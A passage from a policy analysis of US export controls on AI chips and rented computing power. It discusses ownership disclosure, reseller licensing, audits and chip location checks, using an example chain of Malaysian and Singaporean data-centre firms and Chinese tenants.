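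The delay of a model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, shows how hard it will be to isolate the rule's effect. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. According to The Business Times, one source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against *distillation*, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Z.AI still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the chip restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only a week old, so the source was predicting its effect on the release, not using it to explain the missed November date.

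Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that week. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, better methods can partly make up for having fewer chips, though the same methods would presumably produce a stronger model on a larger cluster.

### Empty racks in South-East Asia

Some of the rule's economic harm falls on countries that have broken no American law. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), and projects that count on Chinese demand are now at risk. That total includes American projects, so it is an upper limit on what Malaysia could lose, and probably a very high one. Singapore's government was still studying the rule's details when *Singapore studying new US rules on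 AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) came out.

As one would expect, the rental price of a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The rule may not explain the whole fall, because it was public for only about the last nine days of that period and new supply can also lower prices. But operators are looking for other customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liquid Compute's chief executive as saying that Asian data centres with spare capacity are "trying to broker it into the US". If they succeed, chips that operators had meant to lease to Chinese developers will go to those developers' American competitors, at a slightly lower price.

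## What rules on disclosing owners and customers could require

The remote access rule obliges data centres and chip exporters to look into who owns their customers. A disclosure rule would go further by requiring each company to sign a statement of who owns it, who uses its chips and who paid for them. The company would give the statement to someone who can check it and penalise lying. In the example chain, the names of the three tenants and their Chinese parent would be on file before any tenant logged in.

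A disclosure rule has to specify who files, what size of stake counts, when a company must report changes, who checks the filings and who may read them. Banks and company registries have already faced most of these choices, with mixed results.

### Proposals for computing

The most detailed plan is older than the identification rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested that the US government require large compute providers to run KYC checks like those of banks. For each large customer, a provider would collect:

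- proof of incorporation, and the names of directors, board members and senior managers
- the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner
- a general description of what the computing power is for
- where relevant, details of any subletting

The provider would check the answers against government registers and report customers with a "high-risk" profile. Strong links to a country of concern or funding from an unclear source could put a customer in that category. A customer that could not explain its funding might lose access.

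Egan and Heim's threshold counts the total operations a customer performs, so, unlike the threshold in the remote access rule, it reflects how long the customer rents the chips. But they suggested starting at roughly the computing used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 operations. At full 16-bit speed, the 1,200 H100s in the example chain would need more than six months to reach that figure, and one tenant's 400 would need about 19 months. That threshold is too high for a rule about Chinese tenants. Egan and Heim mainly wanted to find developers of dangerous new models, and they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers.

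In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and several colleagues pointed out that providers already collect much of the information disclosure rules would require, because they use it for billing and maintenance. For riskier customers, they suggested borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, which can mean commissioning an intelligence report on a company or its beneficial owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter rules, under which providers would tie all usage to verified identities and regulators could inspect the providers' customer files.

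The newest proposal is more modest. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for measures that the US government could introduce within about a year. One is for exporters to use specialised software to search company filings for hidden links to restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as medium, and note that it can screen buyers before a sale but cannot monitor them afterwards.

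### Who would file

The US government can reach sellers more easily than anyone else in the chain, but sellers know little about the tenants. Avellar and Grunewald explain that unless Nvidia and the server manufacturers had "knowledge" of a planned diversion, they are also not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on. A disclosure rule could therefore require sellers only to refuse to ship until the buyer had filed.

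The operator should file the main statement, because it has the chips, the customer accounts and the login records. In the example, the neocloud would describe its own owners, its funding and its lease to the broker. The host could file a single page with the operator's name and the power the machines draw. That page would help reveal a false report, for example if an operator claimed that half its chips were idle while the meters showed a full load.

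BIS already requires chip factories to send it quarterly reports with KYC information on some of the companies that design the chips they make. A rule could require similar reports from compute resellers, which don't have to file them now.

### Passing the duty down to a broker

Only the broker in the example chain deals with the tenants, so a rule that covered only the neocloud would produce a file with one customer in it. The duty could reach the tenants in five steps:

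1. The neocloud's lease forbids the broker to give anyone access until that customer has filed a statement.
2. The broker puts the same condition in each sublease.
3. Each tenant files the names of its ultimate parent and beneficial owners with BIS, and receives a reference number.
4. The broker gives the neocloud each number and the amount of computing power that goes with it.
5. The neocloud confirms the numbers with BIS and opens the accounts.

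If a tenant sublets its chips, the new user goes through the same steps.

Some of the contract terms already exist. Morrison Foerster advises operators to include audit rights, grounds for suspending or ending a lease, and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks. But a neocloud whose only customer is a broker may not want to enforce these terms, because it would lose all its rent if it suspended the broker.

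The broker should therefore also have its own legal duty. Foreign companies that resell American chips are liable under the EAR, but a broker that never owns or holds a chip may argue that it hasn't exported or transferred anything. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer basis for regulating such a broker. Without that law, BIS could make the neocloud's access to new chips depend on the broker's filing.

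### Stakes of 10, 25 and 50 percent

Suppose the British Virgin Islands company at the top of the chain has five shareholders, who own 40, 24, 15, 12 and 9 percent. The disclosure threshold determines how many of them the company has to name.

| Smallest stake that counts | Shareholders the company must name | Share of the company they own |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | None | 0 percent |
| 25 percent | One | 40 percent |
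| 10 percent | Four | 91 percent |

A 50 percent ownership threshold makes less sense for disclosure than for the suspended Affiliates Rule, because a company that meets the rule's threshold faces severe restrictions, while an owner named on a disclosure form does not. The usual threshold is 25 percent, which Egan and Heim take from US rules on company ownership, along with an alternative test of "substantial control". For a neocloud with few shareholders, a 10 percent threshold would add little work and reveal much more. A company listed on a major stock exchange could instead disclose its headquarters and largest shareholders.

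Owners can split their shares to stay below any of these figures. If the shareholders with 24 and 15 percent are married, they own 39 percent together, but under a 25 percent rule neither has to be disclosed. A rule could combine the stakes of relatives and of people who have agreed to act together. The Affiliates Rule adds up stakes similarly, but only for owners linked to a published list. Relatives such as brothers-in-law are harder to identify, so the form would have to ask about family ties directly.

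### Control without shares

Alibaba's subsidiary Apex had no known shares in Megaspeed, but it agreed to advance billions of dollars and had a claim on equipment in Malaysia. An ownership threshold would have missed it at any level. "Substantial control" might have covered it, but lawyers could argue about that phrase for years. Factual questions would be harder to avoid:

- Who can appoint or remove most of the directors, or block the budget?
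- Who lent or paid in advance more than a tenth of the cost of the chips, and what claim do they have on the servers?
- Has any customer reserved more than half of the capacity?
- Does any shareholder or director act on someone else's instructions?

An ordinary bank would often appear in the second answer. That is not a problem, because the form would record who has influence without implying that the influence is suspicious.

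The form would also need to ask for both the parent company and the people who ultimately own it. Commerce's 2024 minimum list left out the parent, and BIS's 2025 guidance for sellers left out the people. For the headquarters test, the form should ask where senior managers work, since a registered office in the British Virgin Islands is almost no evidence of who runs a company.

### What company registers already hold

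Egan and Heim hoped that a new US database would help expose shell companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies in the United States to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency. Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the duty now applies only to foreign companies that register to do business there. Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that this eliminated most US beneficial-ownership reporting, although banks must still identify the owners of their business customers.

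The database would never have covered the Singapore neocloud, which is not registered in the United States. The exemption matters more for companies that pretend to have a US parent to avoid the five-country licence requirement, because officials can no longer use the database to see who owns a shell company in Florida.

Singapore, Malaysia and the British Virgin Islands all require companies to report beneficial owners, but the threshold is more than 25 percent in Singapore, 20 percent in Malaysia and 10 percent in the British Virgin Islands. All three also have some test of control. A person with 15 percent of every company in a chain might have to appear only in the British Virgin Islands register.

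The larger obstacle for a seller is getting access to ownership records. Singapore and Malaysia mostly reserve their beneficial-ownership records for the authorities, and the British Virgin Islands' register is not open to the general public either. A seller in California can buy the neocloud's public profile in Singapore and see that a British Virgin Islands company holds the shares, but usually can't find out who owns that company. Since June 2025 Singapore has shown the public whether a director or shareholder is a nominee, but it tells only officials whom the nominee represents. A seller who sees a nominee listed can at least ask whom the nominee represents.

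The governments may therefore already have a record of who controls the neocloud, but it may be wrong, because registries mostly record what companies report. Megaspeed's public record did not show the role that Singapore's government later attributed to Alice Huang. Megaspeed's filing with Singapore's confidential register is not public, so it is unclear whether the filing was false or nobody compared it with how the company was run.

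### When to update the answers

A US rule from 2016 required banks to collect the details of a company's beneficial owners again each time the company opened another account. FinCEN has since relaxed this requirement, and on 17 November 2026 it proposed to make the change permanent, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm sees "little value" in repeatedly asking the same customer for the same information.

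A yearly form would miss some owners of compute resellers. Megaspeed changed owners in March 2023 and again that November, so if it had filed a form every January, it would never have reported the owner in between. It would be better to require updates when something changes. An operator could have two weeks to report a new owner, director or major lender, while a new tenant would have to file before it got access. A short yearly confirmation would catch changes that someone forgot to report.

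### Who checks, and who may read the file

BIS has too few staff to investigate every owner. Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors accredited by BIS confirm that exporters have done their KYC checks properly, but no accreditation system exists yet. Even with an audit, an exporter can follow every step of the procedure and still receive a false answer.

BIS could cheaply use its own software to add up the computing power that each parent company uses, if every tenant in every data centre had to give its parent's company registration number. The software would immediately match the three tenants in the example, even if they had leased from three different brokers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a BIS online platform on which language models would review export documents, and the same platform could handle these disclosures. People could then concentrate on the largest customers,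 whom Egan and Heim thought were few enough for spot checks.

Some parties in the chain need less information than others. The neocloud, for example, needs to know how much computing power goes to Chinese companies, but not the home address of a tenant's owner. There is a good case for publishing the names of an operator's parent and main owners, because journalists and researchers uncovered much of what the public knows about Megaspeed. The case is weaker for tenants' names, since many tenants have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy.

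### Penalties and unknown owners

Few American banks complied with the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, Egan and Heim write. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split their payments into smaller ones, a practice known as *structuring*. Congress later made structuring itself a crime. A rule on computing power would need the same provision, because a tenant could just as easily split a lease to avoid being reported.

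Existing penalties for export violations include prison for individuals, and fines and compulsory audits for companies. They work poorly against a nominee in a country that will not extradite. In the Supermicro case, one defendant is a fugitive and officials believe another is in China. BIS can impose civil fines on foreigners without another country's help, though it may struggle to collect them. Threatening to cut the operator off from new chips would probably be more effective.

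Some honest companies would keep quiet if an early report exposed them to punishment. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, has addressed a similar problem in federal purchasing, where suppliers may not know that their products contain chips from certain Chinese manufacturers. It recommends protecting companies from civil liability if they report such chips, or if they made a "reasonable inquiry" and missed them. The protection for reporting would suit brokers well. The protection for inquiry is riskier, because a broker could make a shallow inquiry and then claim immunity. A reasonable inquiry should at least include finding out who is paying to rent the computing power.

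Sometimes a company will truthfully answer that it does not know who the owner is. A disclosure rule could, like the Affiliates Rule, deny such companies the benefit of the doubt and count any tenant with an unidentified owner towards the 12 million TPP. The broker would then gain nothing by not asking. But some harmless tenants with complicated ownership would count as Chinese until they documented who owns them.

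### A model disclosure for the example chain

The form below uses a 10 percent threshold and assumes that the Chinese company pays the rent for all three tenants.

| Question | Truthful answer | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where are the chips? | 1,200 H100s in 150 servers in one hall in Malaysia, with serial numbers | Neocloud |
| 2. Who owns or controls the operator? | A British Virgin Islands company, and the name of everyone who owns at least 10 percent of it, controls it or gives instructions to a nominee | Neocloud |
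| 3. Where do the ultimate parent's senior managers work? | City and country | Neocloud |
| 4. Who paid for the chips? | Lenders, customers who paid in advance, and their claims on the servers | Neocloud |
| 5. Who leases the chips directly? | The broker, all 1,200 | Neocloud |
| 6. Who uses them? | Three tenants, with 400 chips or 6.3 million TPP each | Broker |
| 7. Who is each tenant's ultimate parent? | The same company for all three, with headquarters in China | Each tenant |
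| 8. Who pays each tenant's rent? | The Chinese company, from one bank account | Each tenant, with a bank record |

BIS could calculate from the sixth and seventh answers that 19.0 million TPP goes to one Chinese company, well above the threshold for a licence. The second and third answers would show whether the neocloud itself had a Chinese parent. None of the answers would show what the tenants were training.

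The form also partly protects against omissions, because the chip counts in the first, fifth and sixth answers have to agree. If the broker left out one tenant, it would have to explain why 400 chips were idle. The neocloud's records would show those chips running, and the host's meters might show up to 280 kilowatts of power that idle chips would not use.

The fourth question would have mattered most for Megaspeed, because a truthful answer in mid-2024 would have included the pledge of equipment to Apex.

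### What a nominee who lies could hide

Suppose the Chinese company puts the tenants in the names of Singaporean nominees, who each sign as sole owner. If only one signs, the declared Chinese total falls to 12.7 million TPP, still above the threshold. If two sign, it falls to 6.3 million, and the neocloud appears to need no licence under section 744.24.

A careless lie would conflict with the eighth answer, because the rent would still come from China. Payments have been useful evidence before. According to Morrison Foerster, a defendant who pleaded guilty in one smuggling network had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. In the Florida case, the defendants allegedly wrote fake contracts with customers in Malaysia and Thailand, which could have misled an investigator who didn't also see that almost $4 million had arrived from China.

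A careful nominee would first receive the money through another business, perhaps as consulting fees, and then pay the rent from a Singapore account. The tenant's engineers could work from a Singapore office. The form, the bank record and the login addresses would then be consistent but misleading. To find the Chinese company, someone would have to ask where the nominee's money came from. At $30,000 a chip, 400 H100s are worth about $12 million, so a nominee with a modest salary and no previous business should attract attention, but one who already runs a successful technology company might not.

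If a nominee lied on the form, prosecutors could charge them with making a false statement, which may be easier to prove than what they knew about Chinese AI training. Nominees would probably also ask for more money if they risked prison. But the form would work much better against companies that currently don't ask questions than against people who are prepared to lie.

### The cost for small providers

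Banks' spending on compliance is probably a poor guide to what disclosure rules would cost neoclouds. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. That figure covers far more than identifying owners, and banks have many millions of customers, while a neocloud with 1,200 chips may have only one.

If it cost $10,000 to investigate each of six companies in the example chain, the total would be $60,000. That is less than 0.2 percent of the price of the chips, which would be about $36 million at $30,000 each. The rule should exempt a provider that rents only 16 chips to a university laboratory.

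That requires a minimum size for filing, below the licence threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of their limit. Half of 12 million TPP is about 379 H100s. The three tenants rent 400 each, slightly above that, so each would have to file. Tenants could respond by renting 370 each. The rule would need to count related companies' leases together, and investigators would have to look for groups of customers just under the minimum.

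### Privacy and customer lists

Collecting home addresses and identity numbers creates a risk that someone will steal or misuse them. Owners have usually given the same details to a bank, as Egan and Heim point out, but each new copy increases the risk. If tenants file directly with BIS, the broker and the neocloud don't need copies. Some owners will object that they trust a foreign government less than their broker, and this objection can't be fully answered.

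Customers also want to keep their data and AI models secret, and a disclosure rule would not require access to either. Providers already count chips and hours for billing, so they can report usage without reading anyone's code. Nvidia and some cloud companies offer "confidential computing", which prevents a provider from seeing a customer's data but would not prevent the disclosure of owners and payments.

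Brokers have a stronger complaint, because a neocloud that saw the names of a broker's tenants could offer them a lower price and cut the broker out. The reference numbers would avoid this, since BIS could tell the neocloud the total computing power going to Chinese companies without naming them. If the total were above the threshold, the neocloud could apply for a licence, and BIS could match the application to the confidential filings.

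Providers might also want to compare customer lists to find a tenant that splits its rental among several companies. Egan and Heim warn that competition law could restrict this. They mention *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies learn which names are on both their lists without revealing the rest. It would find a company that uses the same registration number with both providers, but it would not connect two shell companies with different names and numbers unless the providers also compared their owners or bank accounts.

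### Other countries' laws

A Singapore tenant could reasonably ask why it should tell the US government who owns it. The US justification is that the chips remain subject to its export controls wherever they are. This gives BIS leverage over a neocloud that wants more chips, but the neocloud must still follow local privacy and banking law. It might therefore face a penalty in one country for complying with the other's rules.

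The Bureau of Industry and Security has already threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule. The possible consequences include import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. Such threats may persuade a government to act against a company like Megaspeed. They are less appropriate where a country's ordinary privacy law forbids a transfer of personal data, because enforcing such a law is different from tolerating evasion. If the United States acted alone, strict rules could also push customers towards providers in countries with weaker disclosure requirements.

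Finance offers a more cooperative model. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards for identifying customers and owners. Each member writes them into its own law, and the organisation publishes a list of countries that fail to do so. Egan and Heim propose a similar body for computing power. Singapore could then collect the tenants' statements under its own law and answer American questions about particular companies without giving BIS all of them.

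An international body would take years to set up, but two governments could start exchanging information sooner. Singapore has the confidential register of controllers, and the United States has evidence from its smuggling cases. For the exchange to work, the United States would have to share more than it did when Singapore asked about Supermicro.

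## What licensing and inspecting compute resellers could require

Even if every company in the example chain filed a truthful statement and BIS learned that one Chinese company was using all 1,200 chips, the statements alone would not let BIS shorten the lease, limit its size or send someone to count the servers. Those controls require at least one company in the chain to hold a permission that has conditions and that a government can withdraw.

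A government could require a license for each shipment of chips, for the company that runs them, or for the business of reselling computing power.

### A licence for each shipment

Most advanced chips bound for Malaysia have needed a licence since November, so BIS could add conditions for resellers without a new law. Four would be useful:

- The neocloud admits auditors at short notice.
- It records every large lease, with the tenant's parent company, the number of chips and the source of the rent.
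- Nobody sublets chips without written consent.
- The neocloud reports a change of owner before it happens.

In the example chain, BIS could hold back the 1,200 H100s until it knew who owned the British Virgin Islands company. The broker would not apply for a licence, because it never receives a chip. But the neocloud would break its licence terms if it gave access to an undeclared tenant, so it would have to write the limits on subletting into the broker's lease.

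BIS has the most influence before the chips ship. Once they are running, it can fine the neocloud for breaking a condition, but it can't easily get the chips back, and the neocloud may not need another shipment for years. Some pending bills listed in Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) would help, for example by raising the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million per violation or four times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At $30,000 a chip, four times the value of this order is $144 million.

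Another change would extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. Some Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so under the present limit the government could run out of time to punish a false statement while the customer is still using the chips.

### Approval of the operator in advance

BIS could instead approve the neocloud itself, as it does with companies under the validated end-user programme. It could examine the neocloud's lenders as well as its owners and customers. An approval might last two years and cap the number of chips.

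This design handles changes of ownership better, because a sale can automatically end the company's approval. Under that rule, BIS would have had to examine both of Megaspeed's new owners in 2023 before the company could keep buying chips as an approved operator.

In the example chain, the approval could list the neocloud's customers, including the broker. The neocloud would then need BIS's agreement before the broker brought in a tenant with a Chinese parent. If the broker refused to name its tenants, the neocloud could not open their accounts.

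The main sanction is withdrawing the approval, which is serious for a neocloud that plans to grow. A neocloud with full data halls and long contracts could manage without new chips for some time, although BIS could also cut off its spare parts by adding it to the Entity List.

### A licence to trade as a reseller

A reseller licence would regulate the broker directly. Any company that rented out more than a set amount of computing power would need one, much as money-transfer companies need licences in many countries. An examiner could demand to see the broker's leases, and would find that one Chinese company was paying for three tenants with 400 chips each. If the broker lied or refused to cooperate, the licensing authority could close the business.

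The obvious authority over a broker in Singapore is Singapore's own government. US law has only a few ways to reach a foreign broker that holds no chips, and most are indirect.

The most practical option is probably to forbid operators that use American chips from dealing with unlicensed brokers. BIS could make this a condition of a shipment licence or an operator's approval.

BIS could also restrict what Americans do. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends requiring licences for cloud access, partly through rules on US persons, though its recommendation is aimed at providers inside the United States. A similar rule could stop an American engineer or bank from serving an unlicensed broker abroad, but it would have little effect on a broker with no American staff or bankers.

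Putting the broker on the Entity List might restrict it less than expected, because a broker may need very few American goods and, under BIS's 2009 reasoning, could still rent computing power. But a listing could ruin its business, since hosts and lenders tend to avoid listed companies.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority, including over a broker that was merely negligent.

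| | Licence for each shipment | Approval of the operator | Licence to trade as a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | BIS, with other agencies | BIS | The host government, or BIS under a new law |
| Who needs it in the example | The seller of the 1,200 H100s | The neocloud | The broker |
| Main sanction | A fine, or refusal of the next shipment | No new chips | Loss of the right to trade |
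| How it reaches the broker | Terms in the neocloud's lease | A list of approved customers | Directly |
| Main weakness | Little influence after delivery | Little effect on operators that need no more chips | Brokers can move to countries without it |

Governments could combine these approaches. For the example chain, the best combination is probably American approval for the neocloud and a Singaporean licence for the broker, because each authority would then regulate a company it can punish.

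### Audits, subleases and forged papers

Audit conditions should let auditors come with a day's notice and choose which servers to test. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a bill on chip smuggling provides for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so a company could move things before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, given the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

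A complete ban on subleasing would put brokers out of business, including honest ones that find capacity for small customers. Requiring official consent would be milder, but officials would need a deadline so that delays don't block leases nobody objects to. Ten working days seems reasonable for a tenant whose parent company is known.

Licensing authorities should also expect forged documents. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors allege that three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million, using false end-user certificates and sham buyers in Thailand. Of these servers, 600 allegedly contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. The failed purchases suggest that careful sellers can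 catch false papers, though successful forgeries are less likely to appear in court records.

### How many data centres BIS can inspect

Congress has given BIS an additional $44 million to combat illegal technology exports, according to Gerut, including funding for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, who carry out end-use checks. For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions. That would double the export control workforce, so BIS presumably has somewhat over 500 positions now. Most of these staff work in the United States, and they handle goods ranging from missile parts to machine tools.

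Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A team of inspectors that spent a week at each would need more than two years to visit them all. Some of these sites are probably unfinished or contain no AI chips, which would shorten the list. Even so, a team that came every two years could easily miss tenants who stayed for only a year.

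BIS officers also need the host government's cooperation, which is much easier to get in Malaysia or Singapore than in China. Visits to check on chipmaking equipment in China require permission from the authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by security personnel, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP. BIS could therefore inspect chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia far more easily than chips they own in Shenzhen.

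Independent auditors could do most of the counting, leaving BIS officers to follow up suspicious results. An insider may be more useful than either for finding a hidden owner, because an employee knows who gives the orders, which an inspector might not learn from weeks on site. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports to BIS, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). But the bill is aimed at illegal exports, so someone who reported a secret but lawful owner might not qualify for a reward.

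### How a chip can show where it is

Software could take over part of the counting. A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

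Because the number is random, nobody can record an old reply and play it back. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could not avoid detection by leaving an ordinary computer in Malaysia to reply instead, because that computer would not have the chip's key, and forwarding the request to the chip in China would take just as long.

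Real replies are slower than the minimum because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. A chip 50 kilometres away may look as if it could be 500 kilometres away. Such errors cast suspicion on honest operators, but they do not make a smuggled chip look closer than it is. Extra landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be, since it must be within range of all of them.

The method can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but probably not a data hall in Johor from one in neighbouring Singapore. It works less well near China's borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip that replied to a landmark in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could be in either Vietnam or China.

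Developers have demonstrated this type of check on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). Its main use is to compare a chip's declared destination with its real location. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers depend on exporters being unable to make this comparison. GeoComply sells location technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the smuggling cases support it.

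The checks would have helped with Megaspeed. Chips switched off in unopened boxes could not have responded, but Nvidia would have had a list of their serial numbers for Megaspeed to explain. Dummy servers without genuine chips could not have signed a response.

However, a location check does not identify the neocloud's owner or tenants. The key belongs to the chip, so the reply stays the same when either changes. In the example, all 1,200 chips would still send replies from Malaysia if the broker replaced Singaporean tenants with Chinese ones, or if a new owner bought the British Virgin Islands company.

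### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Under the committee's text, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Besides timed replies, an earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), allows periodic audits and certificates from US-headquartered companies that keep the chips under their control. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without requiring any location software. The draft does not direct Commerce to require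 a "kill switch" to disable chips remotely.

One clause of the draft that bears on hidden owners would let Commerce verify the "ownership and location" of exported chips and keep a record of each chip's current end user. But the record is optional in both the draft and the committee's later text, and the draft does not define "end user". If the term means the company that runs the chips, the record for the example chain would name only the neocloud for all 1,200 chips.

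In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia also announced optional monitoring software that can show where an operator's chips are. This makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to accept. But an optional tool will mostly reassure people about honest operators, because smugglers have no reason to install it.

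A more serious objection is that any new way to communicate with a chip gives hackers another target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the requirement could weaken the systems the chips power. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that timed checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. A function that only signs random numbers should be much less dangerous than one that can shut a chip down. But some users keep their machines off the internet for security, and an audit would be better for them.

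Congress may decide within days whether to pass the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act (on sales of advanced chips to China) and the MATCH Act (on chipmaking equipment). All three are in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish digest of press reports. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee the next day, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

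The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three acts, which deal mainly with shipments. Senator Tim Scott listed smuggling, "third country intermediaries" and remote access as ways around the controls when he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Congress passes only those three acts, BIS will be better able to find a smuggled server but will still have no clear authority over a broker that never handles one.

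### What Malaysia and Singapore are prepared to enforce

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country, as a measure against diversion. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor sends none of them abroad, so it needs no permit.

Malaysia has a great deal to lose in a dispute with Washington. It has attracted almost $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). As soon as the remote access rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. His ministry planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the government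 would also check chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs.

Johari also asked Washington how the licences apply to data-centre services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The answer affects brokers and their tenants, and until Malaysia has it, the government can give Malaysian companies little useful advice.

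Malaysia lacks information about buyers as well. According to a headline linked in The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), Malaysia asked the United States for a list of companies that had bought Nvidia chips. Singapore had the same problem when it asked about Supermicro. A government can't act against buyers it doesn't know about, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that it may downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion.

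On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said Malaysia would accept that chips made there by American companies may go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about factories, so it is unclear how Malaysia would treat Chinese tenants in data centres, but his statement suggests that his government would resist a local reseller licence that excluded customers simply for being Chinese. Five days later he said that negotiations were continuing, that tens of thousands of workers could be affected, and that a common position among South-East Asian countries would strengthen their arguments.

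Singapore has acted mainly against false statements, as in February 2025, when it arrested nine people in a fraud case, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. A Singaporean reseller licence would suit this approach, because a broker that hid a tenant's parent company would be lying to Singapore's own regulator, and prosecutors there would not have to enforce another country's law. Singapore would need its own reason to create the licence, and protecting its reputation with suppliers might be enough.

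### Delay, lost sales and the large American clouds

Companies have good reason to worry about delay, because AI chips are expensive and lose value quickly. At the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, a rack of 72 B300s would earn about $1.1 million in 90 days if fully rented. An operator that had to wait that long for permission to lease the rack would lose that income, which is more than a third of what Indosat paid for each of its racks.

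Waiting for a shipment licence costs a buyer less if it hasn't yet paid for the chips, although it may already be renting space and power. BIS could avoid much of the damage from licensing by exempting small leases, setting deadlines for its decisions, approving reliable operators in advance and explaining the rules better. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support.

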